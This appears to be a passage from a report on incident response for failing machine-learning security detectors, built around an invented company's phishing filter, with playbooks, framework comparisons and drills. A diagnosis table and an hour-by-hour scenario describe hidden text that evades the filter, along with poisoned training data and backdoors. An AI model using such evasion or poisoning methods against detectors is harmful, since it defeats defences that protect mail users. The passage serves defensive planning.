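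The repaired component should then handle only part of the traffic at first, even if it is an old version that staff trust, partly because waiting traffic can overwhelm it. This happened in the Microsoft 365 outage as soon as engineers restarted the servers, so they brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). If the invented company held all its mail during a four-hour failure, its filter would return to a queue of 33,333 messages. A filter that can process mail at twice the normal rate would need another four hours to clear the queue while handling new mail. It should handle new messages first and use the spare capacity for the old ones, so that new mail is not delayed too.

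After full service resumes, staff need to monitor the component more closely for a period and keep the fallback ready. Microsoft advises sustained monitoring after each of its three stages, since one successful test is weak evidence when a model's behaviour varies. The length of the watch period depends on the fault. New reports arrived two days after the February allow list, so a one-day watch would have ended too early. If a fault appears only under heavy load, the watch has to include the busiest part of the week.

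### Rescanning and releasing mail

Restoring the filter protects new mail but does not remove attacks already in users' inboxes. Some products look for these automatically. For example, Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes malicious messages from mailboxes after delivery.

Suppose the invented company used its old rules during the four-hour failure. The rules passed about 32,900 messages, including 67 attacks. If the restored filter rescans those messages and makes mistakes independently of the rules, it will find about 65 of the attacks and wrongly flag 33 good messages. If the company had failed open, the rescan would find about 327 of 333 attacks. The analysts could review the results of either rescan the same day.

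The team should begin with messages that users have opened, because removing an email does not reverse a password theft or a payment. Anyone who entered a password on a phishing page needs a new password, and the team has to check what the attacker did with the old one.

The rescan has to use a version without the fault that let the messages through. If drift caused the failure, restarting the same model and running it over the same mail will mostly repeat its mistakes. The company should also keep the original verdicts, since engineers need them to count the attacks the failure let in.

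Releasing wrongly held mail requires similar care. If the company failed closed for four hours and then released everything, it would deliver 333 attacks along with the good mail. Rescanning first would reduce that to about seven, but 33 good messages would stay in quarantine until an analyst checked them. In a case like Microsoft's in February, the faulty rule had probably also caught some real phishing, so it makes sense to release messages in batches and inspect a sample from each.

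Attackers can exploit the confusion after an outage. Three days after the Microsoft 365 disruption ended, *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) described a large campaign of phishing emails about Microsoft 365 outages. A company's own message about delayed mail could look much like one of these emails. Announcing the release on the internal website is safer than emailing users a link and asking them to log in to recover their messages.

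## The response plan and its rehearsal

Fallbacks, rollbacks and rescans help only if someone on duty knows which one to use and has permission to use it. A response plan settles this in advance. It covers every learned component, and its playbooks set out the steps for particular kinds of incident.

### What the plan contains

The plan begins with an inventory. CoSAI recommends a complete list of the models in production, with their owners, data, risks and importance. The list should also show what each component depends on and what depends on it. The invented company's filter depends on a mail server, a program that extracts features and a supply of labels. The quarantine, the retraining process and any triage agent that treats delivery as evidence that a message is safe all depend on the filter. The triage agent's dependency is easy to miss because the agent keeps running after the filter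 fails and closes alerts based on a check that no longer works.

The plan then lists the service levels for each component and the measured triggers for moving between them. Each trigger needs a named person to act on it and a deputy for nights and holidays.

The plan must also specify who may switch a component off. Nelson and colleagues advise naming the roles that can disconnect or shut down systems, and note that senior leaders may keep the decision for critical services. In CoSAI's sample chart for taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, an AI engineer does the work, and the legal team is among those to consult. This arrangement suits a public chatbot better than a mail filter, because an hour's delay to consult a lawyer while mail arrives unfiltered lets through 83 attacks. The company can instead let the analyst on duty move to any tested fallback without approval.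 A manager should approve stopping all mail, because that halts business, and returning to normal service, because doing so too early can restart the incident.

Evidence can disappear within hours, so the plan should include a script that copies it. For a language-model analyst, CoSAI recommends logging the prompt, the full output, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools called and a session number that links them. Staff should also record their own actions, or they may later mistake the effects of those actions for effects of the fault.

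If a defensive tool relies on outside APIs or datasets, Megas and colleagues advise coordinating with those providers during an incident. The plan needs each provider's emergency phone number and the company's account details, stored where staff can reach them without email. The contract should say what a provider may do without the company's approval, such as deactivating a service to contain an attack.

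Notification rules depend on what happened and where the company operates. A company rarely has to report a drifting filter externally, but it may have to report the theft of a mailbox full of customer records. European data-protection law allows 72 hours after the company becomes aware of a notifiable breach. Employees need to hear sooner. Cloudflare now updates customers at fixed intervals during an incident, for example every 30 or 60 minutes, even when it has nothing new to report.

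Finally, the plan needs criteria for ending an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend using such criteria to declare the end of recovery, and writing a report on what happened and what staff learned. They also suggest deciding how long each containment measure may last, for example an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, or a permanent solution.

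### From symptoms to a first action

| Symptom | Likely failure | Quick check | First action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verdicts, or very late ones | Outage, rate limit or retired model | Send a simple test message and read the provider's status page | Use the old rules and limit retries |
| Errors or strange scores soon after a release | Bad release | Run the previous version on the same mail | Restore the previous version |
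| Planted attacks get through more often over several weeks | Drift | Compare versions on recent labelled mail | Lower the threshold and gather labels for retraining |
| Many misses share an odd feature, but planted attacks are still caught | Evasion or a backdoor | Remove the feature and rescore, then try much older versions | Save the messages and add a temporary rule |
| A trusted copy of the same version gives different scores | Altered model file or settings | Compare the file's hash with the release record | Isolate the filter and use the old rules |
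| Older versions catch an attack that newer ones pass | Poisoned data or a fault in retraining | Find the first version that fails and the data added before it | Pause retraining and use the old rules |
| Good mail from one sender or service is held | Bad update, or mislabelled training data | Check recent rules, releases and labels | Allow that mail temporarily, then rescan what the filter held |
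| Held mail or alerts surge | Flooding | Group near-identical items | Review a sample of each group and protect urgent work |
| An AI analyst closes many cases after finding no records | Lost access to a data source | Search for a record known to exist | Mark those cases as unchecked |

The table gives a starting point, since two failures can occur together and an attacker may imitate one of them.

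No single action works for all of these failures. If a bad release has cut the filter's recall to 60%, rolling back to a healthy version reduces missed attacks from 800 a day to 40. But rolling back usually makes drift worse, and if every backup is poisoned, the company stays exposed while staff believe they have fixed the problem. Retraining suits drift but takes too long to help in an outage.

### While the cause is unknown

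Suppose planted attacks suggest that the filter's recall has fallen to 70%, which means it misses 600 attacks a day, and nobody knows why. The table assumes that the previous version works normally if a bad release caused the fall, and that otherwise it is no better than the current one. It also assumes that the filter and the rules make mistakes independently.

| Action | Attacks missed per day after a bad release | Attacks missed per day for any other cause |
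| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 600 | 600 |
| Restore the previous version | 40 | 600 |
| Use the old rules alone | 400 | 400 |
| Hold any message that either the filter or the rules flag | 120 | 120 |

Restoring the previous version works better than the rules on average only if the chance of a bad release is above about 36%. Holding every message that either the previous version or the rules flag is a better first step because it works fairly well whatever the cause. This would hold about 3,067 messages a day, only slightly more than the analysts can review. Meanwhile, engineers can run the previous version on 200 planted attacks, which takes minutes and shows whether a rollback would help with known kinds of attack.

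This doesn't suit every failure. If the filter is holding too much good mail, adding the rules makes the problem worse, so the company should use the rules alone. If the component is an agent that an attacker may control, staff should first remove its power to change anything.

Until they know the cause, staff should also avoid steps they can't undo. They should keep the original messages, stop the automatic deletion of old snapshots, and pause releases and retraining, since a day without retraining does little harm.

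The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily when they cannot see how far an AI fault has spread. It also says that an AI incident often looks like an ordinary cybersecurity incident at first, and that only later analysis points to the AI. Responders should therefore ask about learned components even when nobody has reported a fault in one.

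### A playbook for the mail filter

The company's playbook could fit on two pages:

1. **Start** if the filter gives no verdicts for five minutes, misses 10 or more of the week's 200 planted attacks, or fails a release check. Also start if user reports or held messages are far outside their normal range.
2. **Open a record.** The analyst on duty notes the time and the symptom, and names an incident lead.
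3. **Save the evidence.** The script copies the model, settings, recent scores and affected messages to storage that the filter cannot change.
4. **Freeze.** An engineer pauses releases, retraining and the deletion of snapshots.
5. **Protect the mail.** If attacks are getting through, hold whatever the filter or the rules flag. If the filter is silent, suspected of tampering or holding good mail, use the rules alone. If the rules fail too, a manager may approve level 4, which delivers mail from known correspondents with a warning and holds the rest.
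6. **Diagnose.** Check the file's hash, compare the current, previous and oldest versions, and rescore the missed messages without their odd features. Then take the first action in the diagnosis table.
7. **Tell people.** The lead informs managers and the help desk within an hour and updates them hourly. The lead calls the supplier if an outside service is involved, and the legal team if an attacker may have reached an account or personal data.
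8. **Clean up.** Rescan the affected mail, remove attacks, reset stolen passwords and release good messages.
9. **Return in stages** after the repaired filter passes its acceptance tests.
10. **Close** when two weekly sets of planted attacks give normal results, analysts have reviewed the rescan, and no temporary rule remains without an owner and an expiry date. Hold a review within two weeks.

Step 5 comes before the diagnosis because the company can protect the mail without knowing the cause. Having the numbers written down matters more than their exact values, and the company can adjust them after each incident or drill.

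### One incident, hour by hour

By 10:00 on a Tuesday, users have reported five phishing messages, when they normally report two in a whole day. The cause is unclear. A phishing course that ended on Friday may have made people report more. The new version of the filter, which engineers released at 18:00 on Monday, may be letting more messages through. Attackers may also have found a new trick.

| Time | What staff learn | What they do |
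| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Reports are unusually high | Open a record and name a lead |
| 10:15 | The course, the release or a new attack could explain it | Save evidence, freeze changes and audit 100 messages that the rules flag and the filter passes |
| 11:00 | 13 of the 100 are attacks, when about three would be normal | Hold whatever the filter or the rules flag |
| 11:30 | The file's hash is correct and the filter misses only 5 of 200 planted attacks. Ten of the 13 attacks contain the same hidden text, and the previous version passes those ten too | Rule out a simple rollback |
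| 12:00 | Without the hidden text, nine of the ten score as attacks. With it, even the oldest snapshot passes all ten | Treat the case as probable evasion and search stored mail for the text |
| 12:30 | The search finds 141 attacks since 14:00 on Monday, 134 of them delivered | Remove them from inboxes and begin a one-hour staged release of a temporary rule |
| 13:00 | One employee entered a password on the phishing page | Reset it, end open sessions, check the account's activity and call the legal team |
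| 13:30 | The rule covers all mail | Watch what it holds |
| 14:00 | The rule has held three more copies and no good mail | Stop holding mail on the old rules' verdicts |
| 17:00 | The account's records show no intrusion | End the emergency and plan the retraining |

The audit at 10:15 answers the first question, because a phishing course can increase reports but can't add ten attacks to a sample of messages that the filter passed. The first attack with the hidden text arrived four hours before the release, which counts against the release as the cause, even though its timing makes it a more tempting explanation than the course. If staff had restored the previous version at 10:15 and stood down, about 150 more attacks would have reached inboxes by the next morning.

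Removing the hidden text would raise the scores whether an attacker had used it to evade the filter or had poisoned the filter to treat it as a sign of good mail, so the rise alone does not prove evasion. Recent poisoning is unlikely because the oldest snapshot, which is about 11 months old, also passes the messages. Engineers should still search the training data for the text, since an attacker could have added it more than a year ago.

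The incident stays open after 17:00, until the retrained filter catches varied imitations of the trick. Some of those imitations can then be added to the weekly set of planted attacks, which did not cover this trick.

### What the main frameworks cover

A company writing its response plan can draw on the four documents in the table, which help with different parts of the plan and define "incident" differently.

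| Document | Most useful advice for a failed detector | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson and colleagues, NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Monitor security tools for tampering and failure, and check backups before restoring them | Its definition of an incident seems to exclude plain drift |
| Megas and colleagues, NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Have people check an AI's estimate of how far an incident has spread | A preliminary draft |
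| CoSAI, AI Incident Response Framework | Lists drift and evasion as incidents and assigns roles for handling them | Its plan covers language models, retrieval systems and agents, not ordinary classifiers |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan), AI-IRS | Assess how well staff can observe and control each AI system | A concept, with procedures to follow |

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US law. An incident must threaten information or systems "without lawful authority", or involve a violation of law or security policy. An attack that poisons a filter clearly meets this definition, but a loss of recall because the world has changed probably does not, even if the filter misses 280 attacks a day. A company that copies the definition should add detector failures to its own criteria, or its staff may treat months of drift as routine maintenance.

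Their guide is also general by design. It contains no playbooks and refers readers to other sources because, they explain, the details of incident response now vary and change too much for one fixed document. It mentions AI only as one of several kinds of risk to consider when making decisions about an incident.

The Cyber AI Profile is more specific, because one of its three focus areas is the use of AI in defence. It recommends monitoring the outside AI services that many defensive tools call, and watching AI systems for unexpected behaviour such as writing files. NIST published the draft in December 2025 and has since renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). According to the project page in mid-November 2026, staff were reviewing comments. The page listed no later draft, although NIST had held three working sessions in April and May.

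NIST also intends to revise its older guide, SP 800-61. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists the revision as future work, along with collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. This suggests that the current guide leaves gaps for AI incidents.

CoSAI's framework is the closest of the four to a working plan. It covers rollback to an earlier model, phased restoration and closer monitoring afterwards. Its six sample playbooks mostly cover language models and agents. One deals with poisoned training data, and a mail team could adapt it, but none deals with drift or an outage. A company can borrow the roles and exercises for its mail filter and write the technical steps itself.

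The Japanese framework sorts AI systems into four groups according to whether staff can observe them and whether they can control them. A hosted detector that a customer can switch off but not inspect is controllable but hard to observe, and the institute warns that this combination leads to excessive countermeasures. An agent that keeps complete records but has no off switch is easy to observe but hard to control. The classification is more useful before buying a product, when the customer can ask for better records or a separate off switch, than during an incident, when there is no time to add either.

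### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

These four documents are voluntary for most companies. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They can achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article does not prescribe a particular fallback. It also requires measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, as a filter's own mistakes can.

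A tool intended solely for cybersecurity will usually fall outside Article 15. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The invented company's mail filter is therefore not high-risk. A system that monitors water pressure in a public supply could be, because it protects physical safety. A system's purpose matters more than its label, so the rules on AI at work could apply to an insider-threat detector if a company also used it to evaluate its employees' performance.

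As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for its rules on high-risk systems listed by use, and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company with a system in scope should check the current consolidated text for the date in force.

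### Emergency access and circular dependencies

A plan can name the right person and the right action and still fail because that person can't log in. Cloudflare reported that in both of its late-2025 outages, its security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed, and circular dependencies slowed the repair. In a circular dependency, fixing one system requires a second system that depends on the first. Cloudflare's staff reach internal systems through the company's own security products, so a network outage can cut off the tools needed to repair the network.

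Customers had the same problem in November. Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, the company's own test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Customers without an open session or an API token could not log in to change their settings, just when some of them most wanted to route traffic around Cloudflare.

The remedy is break-glass access, which lets selected people bypass normal controls in an emergency, with their actions recorded. Cloudflare already had such access, but only a handful of people could use it, and only for a few tools. After the outages, the company listed the tools staff need to see what is happening, find faults and make changes. It then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies.

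On 7 April 2026, after exercises in small teams, Cloudflare held a drill for its whole engineering organisation, with more than 200 participants. The drill gave people practice in using the backup routes, which automation keeps working. A separate communications team practised writing customer updates, because technical findings had not always reached customers clearly in earlier incidents.

The invented company can look for circular dependencies by reading its playbook and checking what each step needs. It might find that the filter's alarms arrive by email, so a filter that fails closed would hold the alarm about its own failure. The playbook may be on an internal website that needs a working login service, and the supplier's phone number may be in someone's mailbox. Text-message alarms and a printed playbook that includes the number would solve all three problems cheaply.

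Emergency access is also a target for attackers. An attacker who steals a break-glass account bypasses the normal controls, and may cause an outage so that using the account looks routine. The company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to open the access, sending an alert whenever someone uses it, and making it expire after a few hours. The emergency account must not be able to disable the alert. Giving more people access makes a quick repair more likely but leaves more accounts to protect, so a small company should probably choose two or three people per service rather than copy Cloudflare's scale.

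### Tabletop exercises, live drills and fault injection

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching any systems. The company could use the Tuesday incident. A facilitator would announce the five reports and mention Monday's release, then see whether anyone proposed a rollback before checking the old version. The exercise takes a few hours and is good for exposing disagreements about authority, but it doesn't test whether the evidence script runs.

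CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with different scenarios and people from several departments. It also recommends technical drills in which staff practise containment and recovery and measure how long they take.

A live drill uses the real systems. Staff might restore an old snapshot on a spare server, call the supplier's emergency number at night, or let the old rules alone decide 1% of the mail for an hour. At that rate, the rules would let through fewer than one attack during the drill. Red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks the organisation, also test whether anyone notices the attack. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) covers two such exercises by CISA. Since results can differ so much, an organisation can infer little about its own readiness from another's success.

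In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something to check that the system responds as planned. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. For the mail filter, engineers could delay verdicts by a minute, block an update or supply an oversized feature file, a fault similar to the one that caused Cloudflare's November outage.

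Silent failures need their own tests. Engineers can send the weekly planted attacks through a copy of the filter weakened to 80% recall, while the normal filter keeps handling real mail. The copy should miss about 40 of the 200 attacks, which should set off the alarm. If nobody responds, the company has found a serious gap without exposing any users. Every fault injection needs a limit on how much traffic it can affect, a condition for stopping it, and a manager who knows it is a test.

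Frequent small tests find intermittent faults that infrequent large drills miss. If the switch to the old rules fails one time in ten, four quarterly drills have a 34% chance of exposing the problem, while a year of weekly automated tests has a chance above 99%. The large drills are still necessary because automated tests can't show whether a tired analyst will find the playbook.

### Whether plans and exercises shorten incidents

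The evidence is encouraging but mostly indirect. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* reports have repeatedly found that breaches cost less at organisations with a response team and a tested plan, and in some years were also shorter. Organisations that test their plans probably also have larger security budgets and better monitoring, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference comes from the plan. The surveys also cover data breaches rather than failed detectors.

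Cloudflare's experience makes it plausible that planning and rehearsal help. The company said that blocked access prolonged its outages, and it has since built and practised other access routes. But its account of the April drill gives no before-and-after times, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A plan also can't remove every delay. A playbook whose first step was to restore the last known good feature file might have shortened the November 2025 outage, but only if someone had thought to include that file in the inventory.

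The invented company can collect its own evidence by timing each drill. It should record when the fault began, when someone noticed, when the fallback took over and when normal service returned. Drills with unannounced faults give a fairer measure than drills that staff expect.

The company can then use these times to see where practice helps most. Suppose the filter stops completely and drills cut the time needed to switch to the old rules from two hours to 15 minutes. That prevents about 117 attacks from reaching inboxes. If the filter's recall instead falls to 80% and nobody notices for 30 days, it misses 10,800 more attacks than a healthy filter would. Responding an hour and 45 minutes sooner once someone notices prevents only 26 misses, so the company gains far more from exercises that test whether anyone notices this kind of failure than from drills that speed up the response.
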